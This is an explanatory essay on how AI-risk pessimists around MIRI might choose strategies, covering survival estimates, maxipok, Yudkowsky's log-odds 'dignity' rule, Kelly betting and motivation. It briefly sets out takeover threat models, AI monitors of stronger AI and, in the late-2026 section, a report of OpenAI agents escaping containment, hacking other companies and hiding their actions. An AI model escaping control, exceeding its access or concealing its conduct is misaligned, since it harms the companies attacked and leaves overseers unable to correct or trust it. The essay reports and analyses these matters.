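# Decision Rules for AI Strategy When Every Route Looks Likely to Fail

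## Who thinks every route will probably fail, and what they must choose between

Some researchers and writers on artificial intelligence (AI), called pessimists here, think that humanity will probably not survive the arrival of superhuman AI, meaning machines that reason and plan better than any human ever has. Many pessimists also think that every known way of preventing the disaster will probably fail, yet they still have to decide what to do with their time and money. Choosing the plan most likely to work is hard for someone who gives each plan only a few percent chance of success, and who may doubt that any of them deserves a career. Pessimists and their critics have therefore proposed special rules for this situation. One is to maximize the log odds of survival, a rescaling of its probability. Others rule out desperate gambles, or plans that rest on convenient assumptions.

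The best-known pessimists are Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president. In 2025 they made their case to a general audience in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

### Why they expect catastrophe

*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a statement of MIRI's position, starts from the claim that AI progress will not stop at the human level. In the board game Go, machines went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest within a year. Engineers build such systems by tuning billions of numbers until the results are good, and nobody can tell from the numbers what the system will do in a new situation. Pessimists expect that training systems to succeed will make them pursue goals, and that the goals will be wrong, much as evolution favored humans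 who reproduced and ended up with humans who crave ice cream. On this view, a superintelligence with strange goals would have little reason to keep people around and would easily win any conflict with them. Engineers would get only one attempt, because they can safely test only systems that are too weak to kill everyone.

Each step has its critics. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of the book, Kraus (2025) points out that evolution, unlike AI development, had no engineer who could pause it to run tests and make changes. Kraus also argues that intelligence is not the same as power, since tighter security at AI companies and laboratories, and cheap AI systems that monitor the stronger ones, would make a takeover harder. Finally, Kraus argues that Yudkowsky and Soares never make clear why they expect a sharp break between AI weak enough to study and AI strong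 enough to end the world. If capability rises gradually, developers might be able to improve safety methods with each generation. These are serious objections to the pessimists' probabilities, but they leave open what someone who holds those probabilities should do. Someone who finds the estimates far too gloomy can still think one decision rule is better than another.

### The routes

MIRI has changed routes once already. From 2000 until about 2022, according to *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, its staff did technical research, mostly on what the field now calls alignment, which means getting an AI's goals to match what its makers intend. Then Malo Bourgon, the new chief executive, wrote in the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that the alignment field was very unlikely to move fast enough to prevent human extinction. The public reaction to ChatGPT had meanwhile made government action look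 a little less remote, so MIRI would now put policy and communications ahead of research. The book grew out of that decision. One commenter on the announcement predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence and would mainly put people off technical work.

MIRI now favors an international halt. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), Yudkowsky wrote that the ban on large new training runs must be worldwide and indefinite, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. The book's campaign page, *March to Stop Superintelligence*, explains that a ban in one country would not be enough because developers elsewhere would carry on. MIRI's governance researchers have compared four ways the world might handle advanced AI and, according to MIRI's newsletter *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026), found that only a halt avoided an unacceptably large risk of catastrophe. They have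 also drafted a sample treaty that would cap the size of training runs and track AI chips. They concede that the political will for it does not exist and that better AI methods could make the treaty less effective. There is some reason for hope, since *Have we already lost?* (2026) cites a substantial desire among voters of both US parties to slow dangerous AI development.

Human intelligence enhancement would make people clever enough to solve alignment, either by selecting embryos for cognitive ability or by "uploading", which means running a person's mind on a computer. Yudkowsky has come to think that solving alignment requires it. In a remark that a reader quoted beneath MIRI's 2024 update, he doubted that civilization as it stands would solve alignment even with 30 to 50 years of hard work, because its institutions cannot tell real alignment research from bogus research. Uploading looks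 decades away and embryo selection needs generations, while many pessimists expect superhuman AI within years. Enhancement therefore depends on a halt to AI development to give it time, so any doubts about the halt apply to enhancement too.

Safety work inside AI companies needs no treaty. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026), an essay in a dispute over whether safety-minded employees should quit those companies, describes the most developed plan for such work. In this plan, companies that take alignment seriously agree to pause together for as long as their joint lead over less careful rivals lasts. They spend those months on alignment research, with help from nearly superintelligent AI, and release their own system just before the rivals catch up. Alexander calls the plan dangerous but defends it as a fallback in case no global pause arrives in time. Yudkowsky and Soares object, in Kraus's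 summary, that an AI able to find alignment techniques by itself would already be too dangerous to trust, and that humans could not tell its good proposals from its bad ones.

### How pessimistic the pessimists are

Published estimates range from about even chances of disaster to near certainty, though they often measure different things. In 2014, before he led MIRI, Soares gave only a 5% chance that programmers would put sufficient safeguards into advanced AI, according to a paraphrase in the *Financial Times*. His estimate of humanity's chances rose into double digits after a conference in Puerto Rico, where he was impressed by the spirit of cooperation. It fell again when the politics worsened and he came to think less of some of the key people.

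In 2021 Rob Bensinger of MIRI polled people who work on AI risk and published the answers as *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*. His second question was how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been" as a result of AI systems "not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended". The five MIRI researchers who replied said 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. Their answers imply a 2% to 34% chance of avoiding the loss, a seventeenfold range within a small organization whose members outsiders tend to assume agree. Bensinger acknowledged that these few replies might misrepresent MIRI in either direction. The question also covers futures in which people survive but lose most of what they might have achieved, so the answers are not estimates of the chance of extinction.

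Other researchers were less pessimistic. Bensinger's first question was about the same loss of value, but as a result of too little technical safety research. Of 19 technical safety and strategy researchers at MIRI and four other organizations, including OpenAI and DeepMind, 11 put the chance above 10%. Bensinger had once predicted that more than 80% of such people would. In a separate survey at about the same time, the mean estimate for existential catastrophe from AI in general was 23% and the median was 10%. Most of its respondents were not pessimists in the sense used here, though a minority must have given very high figures to raise the mean so far above the median.

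More recent numbers come mainly from interviews and talks. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the three most cited living AI scientists, has suggested that 10% over 20 years is a reasonable risk estimate to give governments, but Bensinger and colleagues also quote him in April 2024 putting the risk above 50%. Yudkowsky told the columnist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5% chance of dying at the hands of AI. Kraus, who reported the figure in 2025, thought it premature. Gioino (2026) reports in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* that Soares thinks humanity more likely than not has less than ten years left. Soares also said that he does not think the outcome is inevitable.

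Those last two statements fit together because part of the pessimists' case is conditional. In *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, Soares (2026) argues that everyone will most likely die if someone builds smarter-than-human AI with anything like current techniques. A person can be nearly sure of that and still give humanity fair odds if they expect governments to step in. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, makes a similar distinction in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026). He has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if it arrives in 2027, but he thinks humanity is unlikely to lose control that year. He reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months and wants a pause. Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, who helped write the forecast *AI 2027*, are also alarmed but have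 a plan they believe in. They told Axios (2026), in *First look*, that careful interventions could spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

### Probability, odds and expected value

Suppose someone thinks humanity has a 5% chance of survival. The odds of survival are the chance of survival divided by the chance of failure, which is 5/95, or 1 to 19. If survival has a value of 100 and catastrophe a value of 0, the expected value is the sum of each outcome's value times its probability, or (0.05 × 100) + (0.95 × 0) = 5.

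Suppose this person can back one of two projects. A treaty campaign would raise the probability of survival from 5% to 7%, which is odds of about 1 to 13. Its expected value is 0.07 × 100 = 7. A project to improve future institutions would leave the probability at 5% but raise the value of a surviving world from 100 to 150. Its expected value is 0.05 × 150 = 7.5, which is higher than the campaign's.

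By the philosopher Nick Bostrom's rule of thumb it loses. Bostrom's *maxipok* is short for maximizing the probability of an "OK outcome", where an outcome is OK if it avoids existential catastrophe: premature extinction, or the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential. Only the treaty campaign changes that probability. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought that argues against maxipok, splits the gain from an action *x* over doing nothing useful (the baseline *b*) into two terms:

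gain = (Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b)

P is the probability of avoiding catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. The treaty campaign scores 0.02 × 100 = 2, all from the first term. The institutions project scores 0.05 × 50 = 2.5, all from the second term, which maxipok leaves out. In the paper's counterexample, a world government would cut the risk of extinction by bioterrorism from 1% to 0% but make the future permanently 5% worse. Under maxipok, the government is the better choice, even though it would lower the expected value from 99 to 95 on the same scale.

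The objection to maxipok's simplicity is much weaker at low survival probabilities, because the second term is multiplied by Pₓ. For a pessimist who starts at a 5% chance of survival, an improvement to the surviving future must raise its value by 40% to match two extra percentage points of survival. For someone who starts at 80%, a 2.5% increase is enough.

### What a rule has to settle

When all the options are poor, a decision rule has to cover how to rank them, how hard to try, and what not to do.

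Maxipok can rank options only if the probabilities are known, and nobody can measure whether a year of lobbying raises humanity's chances by a tenth of a percentage point or a thousandth. Rough judgments of this kind have also reversed within a few years. Alexander says that until about 2023 most people in AI safety thought a global pause so unlikely that they prepared for the company route, and that they were right to raise their estimate after ChatGPT. Deadlines also complicate the ranking. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, argues that in a substantial share of scenarios only a pause or a sharp slowdown within six to twelve months can avert catastrophe, and that most non-technical safety workers are pursuing plans unlikely to work that soon. Mowshowitz agrees that a plan is bad if it needs more time than is available, but says the same of a plan that assumes everything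 will happen in 2027 and has no fallback.

How much effort to put in is a separate question. Someone might agree that the treaty campaign is the best option and still conclude that a hundredth of a percentage point is not worth ten years of their life. Soares, by contrast, told his interviewer that he does everything he can to stop the catastrophe, and he has paid nothing into his retirement account for about a decade.

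People who think humanity is probably doomed must also decide what limits to keep, because lying to the public or taking a wild risk can start to seem as if it would do little further harm. Soares can imagine supporting air strikes on foreign data centers that have a real chance of producing superintelligence, and compares those strikes to American ones on Iranian uranium enrichment sites. He is talking about possible government policy. A high probability of doom does not settle what private individuals may do on the strength of their own estimates.

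### The position in late 2026

Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* on September 16, 2026, a year after Yudkowsky and Soares published the book. They gave away 1,000 electronic copies "in celebration of still being alive and fighting" and asked readers to pass them on, because "we need all hands on deck". Most of their review of the year concerned AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. In May, they write, agents broke loose inside OpenAI and reached the internet. By July the agents were hacking other companies, and in August outsiders learned that the situation was much worse than the first announcements had implied. About 700 OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and many of them tried to hide what they had done.

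Soares told an interviewer in October that he took some hope from the Hugging Face attack because the public had seen part of what he warns about happen, apparently without lasting harm. He also brought up a 1948 essay in which C. S. Lewis wrote that if the atomic bomb came, he wanted people to be playing tennis, not cowering. Soares would rather they were lobbying their governments for nonproliferation treaties.

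## Maximizing the log odds of survival

On April 1, 2022, Yudkowsky published an essay urging pessimists to measure their contributions to humanity's survival in a unit that still registers when the chance of survival is tiny. He called such a contribution dignity and measured it by how far it raises the log odds that humanity survives. If p is the survival probability, then

log odds = log(p/(1−p))

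The fraction inside the logarithm is the odds of survival. In base 2, doubling the odds always adds exactly one to the logarithm, an amount Yudkowsky calls a bit. His example is a project that doubles humanity's chance of survival "from 0% to 0%". Both percentages are rounded, so a rise from 0.001% to 0.002% would look like no change but still add a full bit.

*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply to the essay, takes Yudkowsky to mean that we should maximize humanity's log odds of survival. It accepts this for the sake of argument and objects only to "dying with dignity" as a frame of mind for doing it. Other readers questioned the rule itself. Whether the rule is sound depends largely on whether log odds are the goal or only a unit of measurement, like the decibel.

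### How much probability a bit buys

Doubling the odds turns p/(1−p) into 2p/(1−p). Dividing the new odds by one plus themselves converts them back into a probability, 2p/(1+p). How much the probability rises depends heavily on p.

| Starting probability | Starting odds | Log odds in bits | Probability after one more bit | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | −9.96 | 0.2% | 0.1 |
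| 1% | 1 to 99 | −6.63 | 1.98% | 0.98 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | −3.17 | 18.2% | 8.2 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 3.17 | 94.7% | 4.7 |

Ten bits of log odds raise humanity's chance of survival from 0.1% to just over 50%. The first bit adds a tenth of a percentage point, and the last adds nearly 17 points.

Plotted against log odds, probability follows an S-shaped line that Yudkowsky calls the logistic success curve, flat at both ends and steepest in the middle. Its slope gives the exchange rate for small efforts. Write x for the log odds in natural logarithms, so that x = ln p − ln(1−p). Differentiating gives dx/dp = 1/p + 1/(1−p), which simplifies to 1/(p(1−p)). Turned upside down, this is

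dp/dx = p(1−p)

The slope of survival probability against natural log odds is 0.25 at a survival probability of 50%, 0.0475 at 5% and about 0.001 at 0.1%. A small increase in log odds therefore raises the probability of survival about 250 times as much at 50% as at 0.1%. One bit, which doubles the odds, adds the most probability when it raises survival from 41.4% to 58.6%.

Yudkowsky had used the curve before, in MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a 2017 dialogue. In it, an investor named Amber has backed a company building drones to buy and sell goods in poor countries. The head of the company sees no need to worry about security yet, but Amber asks a security expert, Coral, to advise him anyway, because raising the chance of a secure system from 0% to 10% would be worth a great deal. Coral answers that hard work multiplies the odds rather than adding percentage points.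 If the odds against the project start at 1,000,000 to 1, some very tactful advice might bring them to 200,000 to 1, but both chances round to 0.0%. Coral adds that if the project had a 15% chance, it could make sense to look for ways to raise that to 30% or 80%.

Counted in bits, the tactful advice would be the better choice, because multiplying the odds by five gains 2.3 bits, while raising the other project's chances from 15% to 30% gains only 1.3. But the advice raises the probability of success by only 0.0004 percentage points, compared with 15 for the other project. Coral concludes that people have to give up on what they can't save, and that Amber might try to get a different drone project started. Five years later, Yudkowsky used the same curve to encourage people to keep gaining bits in a situation he thought nearly hopeless. The situations differ because Amber can put the money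 into another project, while humanity has no second attempt. A pessimist can still leave AI risk for another cause, and the curve's slope, p(1−p), is a reason to consider it.

### Agreeing on bits while disagreeing about doom

Measuring progress in bits can help people with very different survival probabilities agree on how much a piece of work has achieved. Paul Christiano disagreed with most of the factual claims in Yudkowsky's essay but liked the framework, partly for this reason. He imagined a theoretical breakthrough that both men would consider a smashing success. It might lower Christiano's estimate of the risk of doom from 20% to 10%, and Yudkowsky's from 99% to 98%. That would halve the risk by Christiano's estimate but cut it by only about a hundredth by Yudkowsky's. In log odds the two changes are nearly equal, because Christiano's odds of survival rise from 4:1 to 9:1, a gain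 of 1.2 bits, and Yudkowsky's from 1:99 to 1:49, a gain of 1.0.

Another commenter compared the problem to opening a combination lock in the dark without knowing how many dials it has. Learning one digit is worth 3.3 bits whether there are three dials or ten, but someone who believes there are ten expects to need many more digits.

A third commenter described a model in which effort adds log odds at a steady rate, though it isn't obvious that this holds in general. Suppose that alignment succeeds if the quality of the research exceeds a threshold t. The quality is uncertain and follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve, with mean m and spread s. The chance of clearing the threshold is then 1/(1 + e^(−(m−t)/s)), and the natural log odds are (m−t)/s. Each unit of improvement in m adds 1/s, whatever the value of t. Optimists and pessimists who disagree about t can therefore still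 credit a project with the same number of bits.

That result depends on the choice of distribution. If quality instead follows a normal distribution, moving the mean from three standard deviations below the threshold to two multiplies the odds by about 17, while moving it from one standard deviation below to the threshold itself multiplies them by about 5. Pessimists, who think the threshold is far away, would then credit the same research with more bits than optimists would.

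People can also disagree about how many bits a project is worth when it opens a separate route to survival instead of removing an obstacle that every route shares. Suppose a campaign raises the chance of a successful halt to AI development from 1% to 2%. Someone who thinks nothing else could save humanity would count this as a gain of about one bit. Someone who thinks the other routes together have an independent 20% chance would put the total chance of survival at 21.6% instead of 20.8%, a gain of 0.07 bits. Bits therefore lose much of their advantage as a common measure when pessimists are choosing between routes, which is when they most need one.

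### When the rule changes the ranking

Log odds rise whenever probability rises, so someone who first works out a single overall survival probability for each option will make the same choice whether they maximize probability or log odds. A treaty campaign that raises survival from 5% to 7% raises the log odds from −4.25 to −3.73 bits, and a rival project that reached 8% would beat it on both scales. Used this way, the rule ranks options exactly as Bostrom's maxipok does if an OK outcome means survival. One commenter compared this to measuring wealth in dollars, which doesn't commit people to valuing every dollar equally.

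The equivalence holds only for ranking options by survival. It doesn't help someone decide how many years of their life to devote to a project, because that depends on how much the project raises the probability of survival. A bit of log odds gained at 50% raises that probability about 167 times as much as a bit gained at 0.1%.

The advice changes if someone averages the log odds of survival over the possible states of the world and chooses the option with the highest average. This can reverse a ranking of options, because the average of several log odds generally differs from the log odds of the average probability. It also gives a one-bit gain in log odds the same weight in a nearly hopeless world as in a promising one, which matters to anyone dividing their effort between the two.

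### The lottery objection

A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay showed what goes wrong with averaging. Suppose that one option will leave humanity with either a 0.1% or a 1% chance of survival, depending on the toss of a coin. The overall survival probability is halfway between, at 0.55%. The alternative is a sure 0.5%, meaning that the chance of survival will be 0.5% however the coin lands. The average log odds of the lottery are

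½ log₂(1/999) + ½ log₂(1/99) ≈ ½(−9.96) + ½(−6.63) ≈ −8.30 bits

A sure 0.32% chance of survival has the same log odds as the lottery's average. The sure 0.5% chance scores higher, at −7.64 bits, so anyone who maximizes average log odds will choose it over the lottery. Yet if 100,000 worlds faced this choice, about 550 would survive by taking the lottery and only 500 by taking the sure 0.5% chance.

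Expected-utility theory rules this out. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's choices between lotteries satisfy a few axioms, the person acts as if they assigned a number, a utility, to each final outcome and maximized its expected value. The axioms require that the person can compare any two lotteries and that their preferences never run in a circle. No outcome may be so good or so bad that no probability can offset it, and mixing the same third lottery into both options, in the same proportion, must not reverse a preference. In the survival problem there are only two final outcomes. If survival has a utility of 1 and extinction a utility of 0, the expected utility of an option is

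p × 1 + (1−p) × 0 = p

Other utilities give the same ranking as long as survival has the higher utility. So someone who accepts the axioms and cares only about survival must rank options by p.

Expected-utility theory also treats a lottery over other lotteries as equivalent to a single lottery with the same final probabilities. Averaging log odds violates this equivalence because the score depends on when the uncertainty resolves. The same option beats the sure 0.5% when it is described as a 0.55% chance of survival, but loses when it is described as a coin toss followed by a further gamble.

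Once every uncertainty is resolved, humanity has either survived, with a probability of 1, or died out, with a probability of 0. The log odds are then plus or minus infinity and have no meaningful average. To get any advice from the rule, someone has to choose which uncertainties to imagine resolved and which to leave open, and the definition of log odds does not determine that choice. The commenter also raised the related question of whether uncertainty about logic and mathematics, such as whether a certain alignment method could work even in principle, should count in the same way as uncertainty about one's location in a larger reality.

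*the bayesian mindset* describes a large family of theorems whose shared lesson is that people either choose as if they were maximizing expected value or make decisions that are inconsistent, self-defeating or at least odd. Oddness alone might be tolerable, but averaging log odds can do real damage because it can make information look harmful.

Suppose that researchers put survival at 0.55% because they think they are equally likely to live in a world where the chance is 0.1% or one where it is 1%, and that a free study would tell them which. Before the study, their log odds are −7.50 bits. Afterward, they will be either −9.96 or −6.63, which averages −8.30. The study therefore lowers their average log odds by 0.8 bits merely by informing them. Now suppose that knowing the answer would also let them multiply the odds of survival by 1.5 in either world. That adds only 0.58 bits, so someone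 who maximizes average log odds would refuse the study, even though it would raise the overall chance of survival from 0.55% to 0.82%.

The trouble comes from the way log odds curve when plotted against probability. The second derivative of ln(p/(1−p)) is

(2p−1)/(p²(1−p)²)

which is negative below 50% and positive above it. Spreading out the possible survival probabilities lowers the average log odds in the bottom half of the range and raises it in the top half. Anyone following the rule will avoid risk when things look bad and seek it when they look good. For an example in the top half, take an even chance of 99% or 99.9%. Overall survival is 99.45%, but the average log odds match a sure 99.68%, so the lottery ranks above a sure 99.5%. An optimist who followed the rule would give up 50 worlds in every 100,000 for the sake of a gamble.

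When survival is very unlikely, caution can give up a much larger share of the available chance. Suppose one option gives a sure 1% chance of survival, and another is equally likely to give 0.01% or 5%. The gamble's overall survival probability is 2.5%, but its average log odds equal those of a sure 0.23%, so the rule favors the sure 1% and gives up more than half of the available chance. A pessimist may have good reasons to doubt that such a gamble is as good as it looks, but the rule rejects it even if every number is correct.

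### Betting a fraction of the bankroll

Yudkowsky replied that log odds are a guide for the short term. "Long-term, you play for absolute probabilities," he wrote, but at least until humanity is off the low end of the curve, people should collect gains in log odds that build on each other. He compared this to a gambler staking only part of a bankroll. The comparison assumes that there will be more chances to improve the log odds, that nobody expects a chance to make a large gain in probability all at once, and that returns diminish if humanity gets far enough up the curve.

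The betting rule comes from John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, who published it in 1956. Imagine a bet that doubles the stake 60% of the time and loses it otherwise. Staking everything in every round maximizes expected winnings, because each round multiplies the expected bankroll by 1.2, but a single loss ends the game. Kelly's gambler stakes the fraction f of the bankroll that maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth:

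0.6 ln(1+f) + 0.4 ln(1−f)

Setting the derivative to zero gives f = 0.2. After 100 rounds, a gambler who stakes a fifth of the bankroll each time will typically have about 7.5 times the starting amount. Staking everything each time leaves the gambler less than one chance in a billion billion of having any money left. Yudkowsky's example was a bet with a 51% chance of doubling the bankroll and a 49% chance of bankruptcy. It has a positive expected return, but a gambler who expects to bet again should turn it down. Kelly's formula gives a stake of 2%.

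Gamblers still argue about what justifies the Kelly formula. creedofhubris, a professional gambler, quotes Kelly's explanation that he used the logarithm because it "is additive in repeated bets", not because of how much people value money. *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility* argues instead that nearly all the good arguments for the formula assume somewhere that the value of money rises with the logarithm of the amount. According to *Kelly Criterion is for Cowards*, Kelly betting gives the fastest long-run growth whatever the gambler values, but however many bets there are, it maximizes expected utility only for someone whose utility is the logarithm of wealth.

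The last point limits how far the comparison supports Yudkowsky. For someone who cares only about survival, utility is proportional to the final survival probability, so repetition can make average log odds a useful guide for reaching a high probability, but not the right goal.

In an invented example, the probability of survival starts at 0.1%, and each round offers a choice of two projects. The safe project doubles the odds of survival. The risky one has an even chance of multiplying them by 5 or dividing them by 10, an average loss of half a bit. Under the log-odds rule, the safe project is therefore always the better choice. The table compares the results of always choosing the safe project with those of always choosing the risky one.

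| Rounds | Survival with safe projects | Survival with risky projects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20% | 0.25% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 3.3% |
| 6 | 6.0% | 3.9% |
| 10 | 50.6% | 5.5% |

With only a few rounds, the risky projects are better. When survival is very unlikely, its probability is almost equal to its odds, and the risky project multiplies the odds by 2.55 on average. With six or more rounds, the safe projects are better. Much of the average return from the risky projects comes from rare winning streaks, and once a streak has brought the probability of survival close to 100%, more wins can't raise it much. Yudkowsky's condition about diminishing returns is therefore essential.

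The best stake also depends on the number of rounds, as a puzzle in Communications of the ACM shows. A gambler wins half the time and profits $1.50 per dollar staked, so Kelly's formula gives a stake of one sixth of the bankroll. Suppose the gambler has $100, wants $200, and has only two rounds. After a first bet of $30, reaching the target takes two wins in a row, a one-in-four chance. A first bet of $70 gets there with a single win, a one-in-two chance. Kelly himself made an exception, which *The Kelly Criterion* repeats, for a man whose wife lets him bet a dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. His gains add up instead of multiplying, so he has no reason to maximize their logarithm.

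Survival is also a fixed target. A pessimist who expects superhuman AI in 20 years can hope for many rounds, with early successes making later ones easier, but one who expects it next year can't. With few rounds, the betting comparison supports taking more risk than the log-odds rule allows, at least before counting the harm a failed gamble does to everyone else's efforts.

### If the gains are coming, why be a pessimist?

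The reply to Yudkowsky was that someone who really expected repeated gains in log odds should already assign survival a high probability. The argument rests on conservation of expected evidence, the principle that a person's estimate today must equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. If they expect to become more hopeful on average, they should be more hopeful now. Yudkowsky accepts the principle, and in the same essay describes himself as "a Bayesian who doesn't update in a predictable direction".

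In the invented example, someone who is sure of getting ten safe projects should already put the probability of survival at 50.6% before the first one starts. The 0.1% is only what the probability would be if everyone stopped work. If the 0.1% instead takes future work into account, the chance that the estimate will ever reach 50% is at most 1 in 500, because a higher chance would put today's estimate above 0.1%. The pessimist can still believe that opportunities lie ahead, but must also believe that they will nearly always achieve little or be cancelled out by bad news.

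The rejoinder conceded that someone might build an estimate from concrete causes, such as what the AI companies are doing and which alignment methods exist, and leave out the bare expectation that something will turn up, because nothing specific supports it. Many pessimists probably arrive at their numbers this way. Their figure is then closer to the chance of survival if nothing new turns up than to the chance of survival all things considered, and they should say which they mean. The betting comparison works with the first number, but only the second bears on whether humanity is probably doomed.

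Log odds can still be useful for making progress step by step, a point also conceded in the rejoinder, because partial credit guides the search while complete success is out of reach. WalkSAT, an algorithm for problems with many constraints, changes variables to reduce the number of constraints the current answer breaks, even though an answer that breaks just one is still not a solution. Researchers who train AI to play games sometimes reward it for clearing levels or collecting important items, although their goal is for it to finish the game.

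### Maxipok with warnings attached

One commenter asked why Yudkowsky brought in log odds at all if they are only a unit. Another replied that the essay amounts to maxipok with warnings about how people go wrong when the probability of success is very low. The first warning is that many plans seem to offer a small but attractive chance only because the people who proposed them felt there had to be a plan. The commenter's example was starting a third world war in the belief that this would give humanity a 2% chance of aligning AI. The second is that no available plan will succeed on its own, but many smaller efforts would make it easier for an unexpected good plan to work. For example, electing a president who reasons carefully wouldn't solve alignment, but it would make the White House more likely to act on a warning like Albert Einstein's 1939 letter to Franklin Roosevelt about the atomic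 bomb.

The rule is most defensible when the goal is still the overall probability of survival and bits are used to make small contributions visible and easier to compare. Keeping that goal avoids the lottery objection. A defender of the essay took much the same view, saying that dignity reframes the goal of surviving and building a flourishing civilization in order to guard against wishful thinking.

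The warnings are claims about people and don't follow from the mathematics. If pessimists tend to overrate dramatic plans, they should lower the survival probabilities they assign to those plans. Averaging log odds would be a poor substitute, because it penalizes every gamble whose possible survival probabilities are spread out below 50%, even when those probabilities are accurate.

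## "Death with dignity" as a way to stay motivated

Yudkowsky hoped that talk of dignity would keep people working. Someone who cares only whether humanity survives could spend ten years raising its chances from 0.1% to 0.2% and would most likely still fail.

*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds*, a summary of the essay, describes how many people react to likely failure by doing nothing when they could be doing whatever has the best chance of success. They give up alignment research and lie in bed depressed, or spend a technology company's salary on short-term pleasures.

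### Changing the goal instead of the belief

The summary lists three remedies. The ideal one is for people to change their psychology so that a tiny chance of success is enough to motivate them, but this has proved very hard. The second is to change their beliefs and decide that some plan will probably work after all. The summary calls this hope and describes it as a popular trick among people who expect doom. The third remedy, Yudkowsky's, is to change the goal from humanity's survival to raising the log odds of it. Unlike survival, which is all or nothing, this goal rewards each bit of progress, whether or not humanity survives. Yudkowsky added a personal reward, joking that anyone who helps humanity die with one more point of dignity earns a hundred points for themselves.

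Both the second and third remedies can mislead people, because the best plan under a new belief or goal may differ from the best plan under the old one. According to the summary, Yudkowsky thinks a false belief does more damage than a new goal because beliefs are connected. A researcher who decides that a favorite alignment method will work has to explain away the evidence against it, and will soon make bad predictions about AI in general. A new goal doesn't change the researcher's beliefs about the world, and usually doesn't change how they rank projects.

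The summary defends the third remedy by suggesting that pursuing dignity is like "trying to try", but this comparison shows the remedy's weakness. Yudkowsky had used that phrase in 2008 for the mistake of setting out to try rather than to succeed, which can leave people satisfied once they have made an effort. People pursuing dignity can make the same mistake if they start awarding themselves points for hard work. One commenter on the essay warned against this reading, saying that attempts with no chance of working earn no dignity because only a real improvement in the odds counts.

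### What the framing asks of people

Much of the essay answers an imagined questioner, who first asks whether dying with dignity means accepting death and giving up a hopeless fight. Yudkowsky replies that this would not improve the log odds of survival, and that he sees no dignity in pretending not to mind. But he does want readers to stop setting their hearts on survival. He might be wrong about AI in some ways that make the problem easier, but he expects to be wrong in at least as many ways that make it harder. He also doubts that frightened people will suddenly become more sensible.

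Yudkowsky advises against running through the streets wailing of doom, since onlookers would come to associate the belief with people who can't control their emotions. He says anyone who needs to break down should do it alone or with a trusted friend. He is equally opposed to hiding the situation to keep people calm. He writes that he tried for a while not to panic anyone, and it didn't particularly work. He now thinks humanity comes slightly closer to surviving if people can discuss its prospects openly, even if some of them react badly.

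Yudkowsky's advice on pace comes from his own experience. He worked hardest when he put humanity's chances at around 50%, and burned himself out to some degree. He did this deliberately, knowing he wouldn't keep it up forever, and he doesn't regret it. By 2022 he was taking some time off and trying a little less hard. He felt he had already earned a lot of dignity and could be kind to himself.

Yudkowsky was pacing himself by probability here rather than by dignity. Someone who cared only about dignity would have no reason to ease off as the outlook got worse, but he did because the same work now added much less to the chance of survival. That is a reasonable way to use limited energy, but it weakens the framing as a source of motivation, since the people who most need a reason to keep going are given a reason to rest. It also relies on estimates that can change, as Soares's did, and someone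 who burns out when the odds look even may have little energy left if the odds fall and then recover.

Other advice on pacing doesn't depend on the odds. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Spencer Greenberg argued that working flat out is a naive way to maximize output, because people who don't accept their limits undermine the goals they care about. He recommends acceptance, which he defines as no longer mentally fighting the facts so that you can act on them. His example is a patient whose illness is probably terminal, who accepts the odds and does everything possible to improve them.

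Climate activists have practical experience of the problem. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay said it had brought them to tears and asked for mental health guidance. A member of the protest group Scientist Rebellion replied that depression had become a primary threat to the group's activism because it left people unable to act. The group now holds trainings on the subject and asks members which useful activities they could keep up for another decade. In its experience, optimism is neither necessary nor helpful for the kind of hope that leads to action. *A longitudinal mixed methods investigation into young people’s collective environmental action* (2026) partly supports this account. Over six months, taking action was associated with more hope about the climate, closer social ties and better wellbeing. Distress about climate change rose over the same period, but general distress fell.

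*A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, a later essay by a new parent, separates the questions of what to believe, do, think about and feel. The parent believes the world is doomed and can't promise their daughter that she will reach adolescence. In a letter to the child, her mother offers her a good childhood and a house filled with love. Her parents can provide these, though they have nothing to do with humanity's log odds of survival.

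### What was the joke?

Yudkowsky posted the essay on April Fools' Day, with a title announcing "Death With Dignity" as MIRI's new strategy. Near the end, the questioner asks whether the essay is a joke. Yudkowsky answers "Why, of course!" and then calls it a preview of what he might need to say later if matters really get that desperate. Asked which version to believe, he recommends working out what is true.

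Bensinger cleared up the confusion in a comment that Yudkowsky and Soares both endorsed. He said that only the title and that reassuring answer were jokes, and that the rest was Yudkowsky's honest view, with no more exaggeration than usual. The title was a joke because neither a low estimate of humanity's chances nor a way of staying motivated is a strategy. Bensinger confirmed that much of MIRI's research leadership thought success very unlikely and would make decisions on that basis. But MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk, and would become more optimistic if the situation improved. It also did not require its researchers to share Yudkowsky's estimate or his way of coping with it.

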